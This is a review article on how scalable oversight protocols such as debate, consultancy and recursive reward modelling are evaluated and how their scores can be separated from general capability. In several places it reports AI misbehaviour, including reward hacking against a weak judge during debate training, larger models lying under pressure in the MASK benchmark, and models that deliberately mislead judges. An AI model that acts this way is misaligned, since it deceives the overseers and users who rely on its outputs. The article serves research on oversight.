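# Evaluating scalable oversight: what the tests measure, and how to separate it from general capability

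## What scalable oversight is and what a test of it can measure

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that outperforms its supervisor on the task being supervised. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as providing reliable labels, reward signals or critiques that stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Developers care about this because they shape current language models largely through human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training rewards the model for merely sounding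 truthful. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several methods in which AI systems help the supervisor. Testing whether these methods work is hard because a good score may come from a strong model rather than from good supervision.

Bowman and colleagues propose "sandwiching" experiments, in which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. They ask, for example, whether non-clinicians could get only sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal that is outdated or debunked, and the non-clinicians can't directly tell whether its advice is sound.

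Without help, people are poor at telling good answers from bad ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded a language model's answers to 150 patient questions. Based on their grades, 44% of the answers fell into a low-accuracy group. Lay participants still rated low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and reported a strong tendency to follow the advice. The model was an early one and newer models make fewer such errors, but the participants' inability to recognize bad answers did not depend on how many errors there were.

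The lay reader here is the *judge*, the person or weaker model that decides whether an output is right or acceptable. The chatbot is the *overseen model*. A *protocol* is the procedure by which the judge gets help and reaches a verdict.

### The main protocols

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game in which two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. If the question is where to go on holiday, one model might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow only this line of argument and can ignore everything else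 that could be said about either place. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. Some later versions give the two models different roles. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a proposer–critic debate, in which one model answers and a second, the critic, agrees or disagrees with that answer in front of the judge.

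In consultancy, the judge questions a single model (or human expert) that argues for one answer, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant's side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the expert may be dishonest and the rater cannot tell. Their judges answered questions about short stories they could not read, relying on the arguments of human experts, and were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In "open" consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

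Recursive reward modelling trains a series of AI systems, each of which helps people evaluate the outputs of a more capable one. Training uses a reward model, which learns from people's feedback to score outputs as they would. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who propose the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start with a task that people can evaluate unaided. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for instance, the user would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The method assumes that evaluating an output is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail for yes/no questions, though they expect it to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation. The exception matters because many oversight experiments use questions with two options. McAleese, Pokorny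 and colleagues (2024) took a practical step towards recursive reward modelling in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, where they trained critics to point out problems in model-written code for human evaluators.

Process feedback means judging the steps of a solution instead of only its final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems and found similar rates of wrong final answers. But among solutions with a right final answer, at least 12.4% contained a wrong step when reinforcement learning had rewarded final answers directly, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) later found that reward models trained on step-level labels were better at picking correct solutions out of 500 attempts. Process feedback suits mathematics because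 individual steps have checkable answers. Open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such steps, so the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-level reward models for agents in production.

### Training signal or check at the time of use

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish two purposes a protocol can serve. It can supply a training signal that makes honesty the model's best policy, or it can catch a false or harmful output when someone is about to rely on it.

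In training, the judge's verdicts become rewards and the model changes in response. Irving and colleagues designed debate for training, after which the user can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate. But the model may learn reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found this in mathematics. When a weaker model judged solutions unaided, rewards kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer. It also raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, which closed 45% of the gap to a model trained on the answer key (the "performance gap recovered"). Most debate experiments only prompt fixed models to argue, so they cannot detect reward hacking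 that develops during training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say that their own results without training are a proxy.

When oversight is applied at the time of use, the model stays the same and the verdict decides what happens to one output. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who must accept or reject a claim based on an argument they could not have produced. Software companies already face this problem at scale. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, present OpenAI's automated code reviewer as a response to having more AI-written code than people can check thoroughly. The company runs it on every internal code change, and Trębacz, in a talk with the same title, reported that 80% of reactions to it were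 positive. That figure measures whether developers like the reviews, not how many real bugs the reviews stop. One of the risks raised in the talk was that developers would rely on the reviewer too much.

The purpose also affects which errors matter most. For training, Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward. When the model is in use, which error is worse depends on the stakes. A needless objection to a code change may take an engineer a few minutes to resolve, while an accepted security flaw could do far more harm.

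### The quantities that one result can mix up

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. The experimenters have the ground truth, an answer key that the judge does not see. They could report any of several quantities as the result.

The overseen model's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right, measures its capability and would be the same if nobody supervised it. It is also a poor predictor of how well a person will do with the model's help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three language models, all from 2024 or earlier, and to 1,298 people. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group that mostly relied on internet searches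 or their own knowledge. Users did worse than the models partly because they described the case incompletely. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, and users often failed to pick it out.

A judge's accuracy after receiving help is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's accuracy beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, showed them a debate and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. When the language model Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debate to about 79% after it, a drop just short of statistical significance. Someone who saw only the final scores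 would conclude that debate helped the model more than the people.

*Uplift* is the judge's accuracy with the protocol minus the judge's accuracy alone. It was about 16 percentage points for the people in that experiment, and minus 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The *catch rate* is the share of the overseen model's wrong outputs that the judge rejects. It needs to be reported with the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, because a judge who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Zhang and colleagues set separate targets for the two and show how improving one can worsen the other. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected.

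A single formula connects these numbers. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and *c* the catch rate. On yes/no questions, rejecting an answer amounts to choosing the other one, so

judge's accuracy with the protocol = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

The model's own accuracy therefore determines how much the catch rate counts. Random consultancy fixes *a* at one half, regardless of the model's capability. When the model chooses its own answers, *a* is usually much higher.

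### An invented example with 100 questions

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 85 right. The judge alone gets 60 right. The experimenters try two protocols and compare them with a judge who accepts every answer the model gives.

| | Trusting the model | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 85) | 85 | 81 | 76 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 15) | 0 | 1 | 8 |
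| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 82% | 84% |
| Uplift over the judge alone | 25 points | 22 points | 24 points |
| Catch rate | 0% | 7% | 53% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 15 of 100 | 14 of 95 | 7 of 83 |

Both protocols show a large uplift and reach almost the same accuracy. Yet under protocol A the judge has learned little more than to agree with the model. It rejects five answers, of which one is wrong, while five answers drawn at random would contain 0.75 wrong ones on average. Under protocol B the judge rejects 17 answers, of which eight are wrong, while a random draw of 17 would contain between two and three. B still scores below accepting every answer from the model, because the judge also rejects nine right answers, one more than the number of wrong answers it catches.

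Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the same point with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the model. With current models, which mostly answer truthfully, OpenTrust would beat any real protocol on judge accuracy while providing no oversight. They propose measuring the agent score difference instead, which is how much more a protocol rewards a model for arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

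Simply trusting the model gives the best score here, but the experimenters know that the model is right 85 times only because they have the answer key. Oversight is meant for cases where nobody has one. Suppose the model were right on only 50 of the 100 questions, perhaps because it was deliberately misleading the judge, and the judge accepted right answers and caught wrong ones at the same rates as before. Trusting the model would then score 50%, protocol A 51% and protocol B 71%.

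Real experiments show a similar pattern. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2024), the stronger model picked the right answer on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see. On these questions, judges scored higher overall with open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it picked, than with open debate, in which it also faces an opponent. Across the study's tasks, however, judges in open consultancy tended to go along with the consultant whether it was right or wrong, while judges in open debate were much better at noticing a wrong choice. Elasky and colleagues found that where debate helped, it reduced how often judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and left how often they rejected right answers roughly unchanged. They avoided plain accuracy as their main score because it rewards judges who default to one verdict.

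The problem grows as models improve. If the model's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% and the judge's two rates from the invented example stay the same, protocol A scores 92.6% and protocol B 88.3%, although B still catches more than half of the errors and A almost none. B scores higher only while the model's accuracy is below about 89%. At 97%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% adds at most three points to the judge's accuracy, so the overall score mostly follows the model's capability, which tends to rise on many benchmarks at once.

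Measuring the catch rate directly also takes more questions. A set of 100 questions now yields only three wrong answers, so collecting 100 wrong answers takes more than 3,000 questions. The assumption that the catch rate stays constant is probably too optimistic. Kenton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that the questions their consultant got wrong were harder than average. If so, the errors that remain in a strong model would be the ones a weak judge is least likely to notice.

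## Checking whether a benchmark only measures general capability

Stronger models score higher on most benchmarks, so anyone who builds a new oversight test has to check whether it does more than rank models by general capability. In *Safetywashing*, their term for passing off capability gains as safety progress, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this. They give each of many models a single score for general capability and measure how closely the benchmark's ranking follows it. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability, including both of the question sets they took from scalable oversight research. The calculation is easy and informative, but it supports a narrower conclusion about oversight than the one they drew.

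### Computing the capability score

The calculation starts from a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and HellaSwag (completing short texts using common sense). They analysed 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, separately from 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The figures below are for chat models unless stated otherwise.

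They then rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Without this step, a benchmark with scores between 5% and 80% would count for more than one with scores between 60% and 75%.

Next comes principal component analysis. It looks for a set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). The resulting sum is the first principal component, and Ren and colleagues use it as the *capability score*. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then

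capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂.

This one number accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the table for chat models and 78.3% for base models. The scores run from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and are meaningful only relative to the other models in the table. The forum post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented these results, and one of the researchers, adamk, suspected in its comments that a plain average of the rescaled columns might have worked almost as well. Unlike a plain average, the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better.

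The last step compares two rankings of the models, one by capability score and one by the benchmark under test. Ren and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues write ρ as a percentage. They also correlate each benchmark with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They could estimate this for 21 of the 26 chat models. This second correlation does not depend on their choice of capability benchmarks.

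### The result for two oversight question sets

GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search helps little. Its creators hoped its difficulty would enable "realistic scalable oversight experiments". QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages, and some debate experiments use it with the passage hidden from the judge.

| | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
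|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 67.5% between the capability benchmarks themselves. They also cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. They call correlations below 40% low. By these standards, GPQA and QuALITY are simply capability benchmarks.

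Comparing the two results with the 67.5% makes them look slightly more striking than they are. The 67.5% is for pairs of single benchmarks, while GPQA's 77.7% is its correlation with a capability score that combines 12 benchmarks. Combining benchmarks averages out their individual quirks, so most capability benchmarks correlate more strongly with the combined score than with each other. The 12 components' correlations with the score range from 61.5% to 89.7%. GPQA's correlation is lower than 11 of these and QuALITY's is higher than ten, although the components have an advantage because each one is part of the score.

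The small number of models also limits the precision. A standard approximation that treats the 26 models as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 90% for GPQA. The models are not really independent, since eight belong to the Qwen 1.5 family. Still, even 54% is well above what Ren and colleagues call low.

### Estimates of the general factor since 2024

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Several researchers have since repeated the first half of the calculation on newer models and found that a single dimension still dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a method similar to principal component analysis, to a public leaderboard. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. Krakauer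 (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for models released up to the end of 2025.

| | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |

The share of variance that the first component captures depends heavily on which scores are in the table. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, it is only about half. The analysis covers a wider range of benchmarks and estimates many missing scores. Krakauer found that the general factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four models released since September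 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, and Zhu's larger and later sample shows no sign of one.

Part of the general factor reflects when models were released. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of release date from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty interval includes no change. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* includes a related warning that models released far apart in time rank similarly on almost any benchmark, so a wide range of release dates raises correlations. A wide range of model sizes probably had the same effect in Ren and colleagues' data. Their chat models ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and the largest would outscore the smallest on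 almost any test of language ability. A designer who wants to know whether an oversight benchmark distinguishes between today's leading models should therefore compute the correlation among models of similar age and size.

A benchmark designer no longer has to build the table of capability scores for this calculation. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale that can be used to compare models released years apart.

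### The choice of score can create or remove the correlation

A benchmark's scoring rule alone can determine the result of the check. Ren and colleagues measured chat models' calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They scored the same models on the same MMLU questions in two common ways. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and the root mean squared (RMS) calibration error at 20.1%. Both figures are correlations with accuracy on those questions, not with the capability score.

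The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. It is the sum of the squared calibration error and a refinement term, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always states 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their RMS calibration error is zero and their Brier scores equal their refinement terms. These are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. Using the Brier score to measure calibration would therefore make the second model look about five times better calibrated, although it is only more accurate.

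A later audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), found the same effect in R-Judge, a benchmark much closer to oversight. In R-Judge, a model reads stored records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU scores was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe records the model flags and the share of safe records it passes. The correlation was 0.76 for F1, the benchmark's headline score, which combines the share of unsafe records flagged with the share of flags that are correct. It was only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records passed.

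Specificity seems to be the score least affected by general capability, but it only measures how well a judge recognises safe records, so a judge who labels every record "safe" gets a perfect score. The headline score, F1, has the opposite weakness. Labelling every record "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results. Neither score would be safe to use alone in an oversight experiment, whatever its correlation with capability.

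The audit also shows that these correlations are unreliable in small samples. Across the first nine models, specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85. If Wang and colleagues had stopped there, they would have concluded that specificity also mostly measures capability.

### An invented example with five models

The following numbers are invented. Five models, labeled A to E from least to most capable, each serve as the judge on the same set of questions. Each model answers every question once alone and once after reading a debate.

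| Judge | Capability rank | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after debate | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (lowest) | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| B | 2 | 61% | 65% | 4 points |
| C | 3 | 68% | 77% | 9 points |
| D | 4 | 74% | 76% | 2 points |
| E | 5 (highest) | 80% | 87% | 7 points |

Accuracy after the debate ranks the judges almost as capability does, except that C and D swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9. Uplift ranks them very differently: D, B, A, E, C from lowest to highest. The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/120 = 0.1. Whether this experiment appears to measure capability therefore depends on whether it is scored by accuracy or by uplift.

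Subtracting the judge's unaided accuracy changes the ranking here because that accuracy is different for each model. If one person judged all five models' arguments, we would subtract the same number from every score. The ranking would stay the same, and uplift would correlate with the models' capability exactly as strongly as raw accuracy does. In that design, only a different kind of score, such as the catch rate or the agent score difference, could lower the correlation.

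The low correlation for uplift may also mean very little. If each accuracy is measured on 100 questions, and the judges' answers alone and after the debate are independent, the standard error of each uplift is about 6.5 points. The uplifts in the table range from 2 to 9 points, and sampling error could easily produce that spread even if the debate helped every judge equally.

### What the correlation leaves open

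Ren and colleagues computed the correlations of GPQA and QuALITY with general capability from models that answered the questions themselves, without a judge or an oversight protocol. The correlations therefore show that both question sets measure how well a model answers difficult questions. An oversight experiment needs such questions because the overseen model has to be better at them than the judge, but its result is a different score, such as the catch rate. To check whether that score only measures general capability, a designer needs the score's own correlation with general capability, which can be computed only after running the protocol with several models.

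A high correlation with general capability across models would not show that the protocol does nothing. If debate added exactly ten points to the judge's accuracy with every model, the ranking of the models would stay the same, and so would ρ. To measure those ten points, an experimenter has to hold the models fixed and change the protocol. Ren and colleagues accept this for calibration. They say the Brier score may work well for comparing techniques on a single model but misleads when used to compare models.

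They object to relying on fixed models because researchers do not stick to the rule. Researchers who first studied whether image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures proposed metrics that controlled for general capability, but later researchers drifted towards metrics that did not. They argue that once a benchmark becomes popular, developers will raise their scores in the easiest way, by using a stronger model. This is a good reason to prefer scores with a built-in control for capability, such as the RMS calibration error, but it is not evidence against an experiment that did hold the models fixed.

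A low correlation proves even less, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random noise has a correlation near zero with capability, and so does a benchmark on which every model scores near the maximum. Krakauer points out that a saturated benchmark has hardly any variance left to analyse. GPQA's correlation with capability could therefore fall in coming years simply because all leading models answer nearly every question correctly.

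A designer can show that a low-correlation score measures something real only if it agrees with another measure of the same thing. Safety benchmarks often fail this test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability concept ranked models consistently, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. This does not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions. But a label such as "honesty" or "oversight" is a poor guide to how one benchmark's ranking relates to another's. In a more encouraging case, Wang and colleagues adjusted for models' knowledge and found that scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's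 safeguards). The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests.

Zhu suggests a two-part procedure for anyone introducing a benchmark. The first part is to remove the effect of release date from all scores and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The second is to predict scores on the new benchmark from scores on existing ones, and check whether several factors predict them better than a single average. Zhu applied both parts to benchmarks of economically valuable work and got conflicting results. The benchmarks formed no factor of their own, but several factors predicted them slightly better than the average, at least with linear models. The second part works only if the existing set contains related benchmarks. Leaderboards don't include catch rates or agent score differences, so an oversight benchmark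 would need some outside criterion instead.

#### Correlation and slope

Ren and colleagues also briefly mention the slope of a benchmark against capability. A commenter on their forum post, nostalgebraist, asked what it adds. For a straight-line fit, the slope is the correlation times the spread of the benchmark scores, divided by the spread of the capability scores. It measures how many points a benchmark rises for a given rise in capability, while the correlation measures how reliably it rises.

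A benchmark's scores can correlate perfectly with capability and still barely differ between models. If the weakest model scores 50% and the strongest 51%, with all the others in perfect order between them, the correlation is 1, but no developer could advertise a one-point gain as a safety breakthrough. If a new protocol raised the score by ten points, the improvement would be obvious. In reply, adamk agreed that such a benchmark would usually be less open to safetywashing, but added that a small spread can also have causes unrelated to the benchmark's quality. Reporting both the correlation and the range of scores across models makes such cases visible.

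Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlation reflects the history of AI development more than the benchmark itself. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have applied more safety techniques to them. Someone could also lower the correlation by choosing which models to include. On this point, adamk conceded that the result depends on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and recommended computing it within one class of models trained in similar ways. The post itself gives the example of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, on which scores followed scale less closely among weaker models than they did by 2024.

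Such changes are likely if the general factor exists mainly because developers work on everything at once. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, as opposed to a "deep" one, in which a single ability drives all scores. It offers weak evidence for the contingent explanation from a second component in its data, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. These models were good at agentic tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which seems to match Anthropic's priorities. If the contingent explanation is right, a model's ability to find errors in other models' work might also rise or fall separately from its other abilities, depending on what developers train for.

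### Separating what a model knows from what it says

Some newer benchmarks are designed to keep capability out of the score. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for honesty. Earlier honesty tests mostly checked whether a model's statements were true, so a model that knew more appeared more honest. MASK instead checks whether a model's statements match what the model believes.

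Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes/no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The benchmark counts a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy.

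Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 87.3% and with honesty at −59.9%. Larger models tended to be more accurate but to lie more often under pressure. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, which does not count an answer as a lie if it is evasive or if the model has no consistent belief. A small model with little knowledge has fewer beliefs to contradict, so it can score well on honesty. A fairer comparison would count only the facts on which a model holds a clear belief.

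*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, shows a similar split. Among models with published weights, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The hallucination rate is how often a model guesses instead of admitting it does not know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. Like the catch rate, it is calculated only from cases where the model fails, so a model cannot improve it just by failing less often.

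An oversight experiment could use MASK's procedure of first asking the overseen model neutral questions, then use the answers to separate its honest mistakes from statements it does not believe. A judge may catch the two at different rates, which a single catch rate would hide.

### Is oversight research capabilities research?

Ren and colleagues also criticise the field as a whole, writing that many oversight methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement", aimed at better performance on mathematics and question answering. They set out an argument that scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" work, although they list it among "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against the field. The argument is that developers currently rely on labels from ordinary workers, and will need a better training signal to keep improving models that outperform those workers.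 Oversight research would therefore remove a bottleneck that the companies would have to remove anyway. The forum post *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* raises a similar worry. Its author notes that people often motivate the research with the example of an "AI CEO", and replies that nobody should be aiming to build one.

Better oversight can make models more capable, as the critic did in the debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. But the critic also reduced reward hacking, which a developer without an answer key might not notice. A model that hacks its reward less is both more useful and less misleading, so labeling the work "capabilities" or "safety" doesn't show whether it reduces a particular risk.

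The second argument Ren and colleagues list is that other tools could replace oversight. Lie detectors might expose dishonest models, and robust vulnerability detectors might find malicious code. But some of these tools are hard to distinguish from oversight. A program that looks for hidden flaws in a stronger model's code is a critic, and someone still has to test whether it finds flaws that the stronger model tried to hide.

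Much of the disagreement is about whether the errors that matter will disappear as models improve. In the invented example with 100 questions, protocol B cut the share of wrong answers among those the judge accepted from 15% to about 8%. A model that was right 92% of the time would have the same error rate without any oversight. The criticism is strong if models go wrong only because they lack knowledge or skill, since waiting for a better model is then a reasonable alternative to a better protocol. It is much weaker if a model can give answers that it knows to be false. In MASK, models trained with more compute did this more often.

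## Choosing tasks and making the judge weaker than the model

Measuring a catch rate or an uplift requires a task on which the judge is weaker than the overseen model, and a way to find out afterwards which answers were right. Cotra (2021) first proposed the sandwiching design, which provides both, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Later experimenters simplified it in different ways, and whether debate appeared to work in their experiments depended heavily on how they made the judge weaker.

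### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model that is better at the task than they are, and experts check the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't code supervise a model that writes short programs. They succeed if the model performs as well as it would if expert software engineers had trained it. In another, people who speak only one language use a dictionary to supervise a model's translations between English and French.

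Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, for which no simple program can compute a score. The Go program AlphaGo Zero would be a poor subject for such an experiment. It probably plays moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good, but nobody has to judge them because winning and losing already provide an adequate training signal.

Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to make the model reliable until they are convinced they have succeeded. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts then compare the result with a model they have supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. Finally, they judge whether this type of method works for the task and, if not, how often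 and how badly it fails.

The aim is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because no experts will be left to run an outer loop once a model outperforms everyone. Researchers who go through many outer loops on one task may fit their method to that task. Success on a new task, without further changes to the method, would be better evidence than success on the original one.

Bowman and colleagues also introduced two simplifications that many later experiments share. Participants can talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaces the experts. The answer key makes experiments much cheaper, but it limits them to questions with known answers, which rules out most of the fuzzy tasks Cotra had in mind.

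*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuzzy task, in which a model has to write the requirements document for a website that a non-expert has in mind. The system breaks the document into small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the documents met 55% of the intended requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. In the main experiment, however, another language model played the non-expert, and its instructions contained the full set of intended requirements. The result is good evidence that the system can find out what a user wants, but much weaker evidence that a real non-expert would notice a mistake in the finished document.

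### Ways to make the judge weaker

The easiest way to create a capability gap is to hide a text from the judge. The overseen model reads a story, and the judge has to decide from arguments and quotations which answer is right. The model and the judge can otherwise be equally capable, so the experiment tests whether a judge can reach the truth through evidence that someone else has selected. Debaters with unlimited time could eventually close the gap by quoting the whole story, so Michael and colleagues deducted points from the judge's score for every extra round.

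A second option is to use a weaker model as the judge and show it everything. This tests whether the judge can check reasoning it could not have produced. Kenton and colleagues (2024) argue that the gap between people and superhuman AI will probably extend to mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, so experiments should cover gaps in these areas too. But a weak model may judge badly for reasons that have little to do with the protocol. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which would give them little practice at judging debates.

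Experimenters can also give tools or private reasoning to only one side. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave the overseen model, but not the judge, a calculator for grade-school mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues let debaters reason in a private section before each argument, while the judge by default had to answer immediately. Such designs test whether a judge can rely on results that it can't reproduce. The calculator probably created only a small gap, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of these problems. A harder and more realistic test would let the model run code that the judge can only read.

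Finally, the judge can be someone who lacks the relevant expertise, as in Cotra's original design. Carro and colleagues used the same debater throughout, so that the gap between debater and judge varied only with the judge, and measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics before the debate. Their human judges started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some probably began with a mistaken belief. Michael and colleagues' judges had no such beliefs, because the questions were about fictional stories they had never read. The paper lists this as a limitation, since people often have strong views before they hear any argument. Experiments with real non-experts can test whether a protocol corrects mistaken views, but the gap differs from person to person and the experimenter has to measure it.

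### Reading experiments, 2022 to 2024

Early tests of debate on long texts let the judge skim the text. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from a draft of the QuALITY dataset. They hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and to support each argument with one to three short excerpts. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers. The workers could always look at the story, and in one condition they also saw the excerpts, while in another they saw both the excerpts and the arguments.

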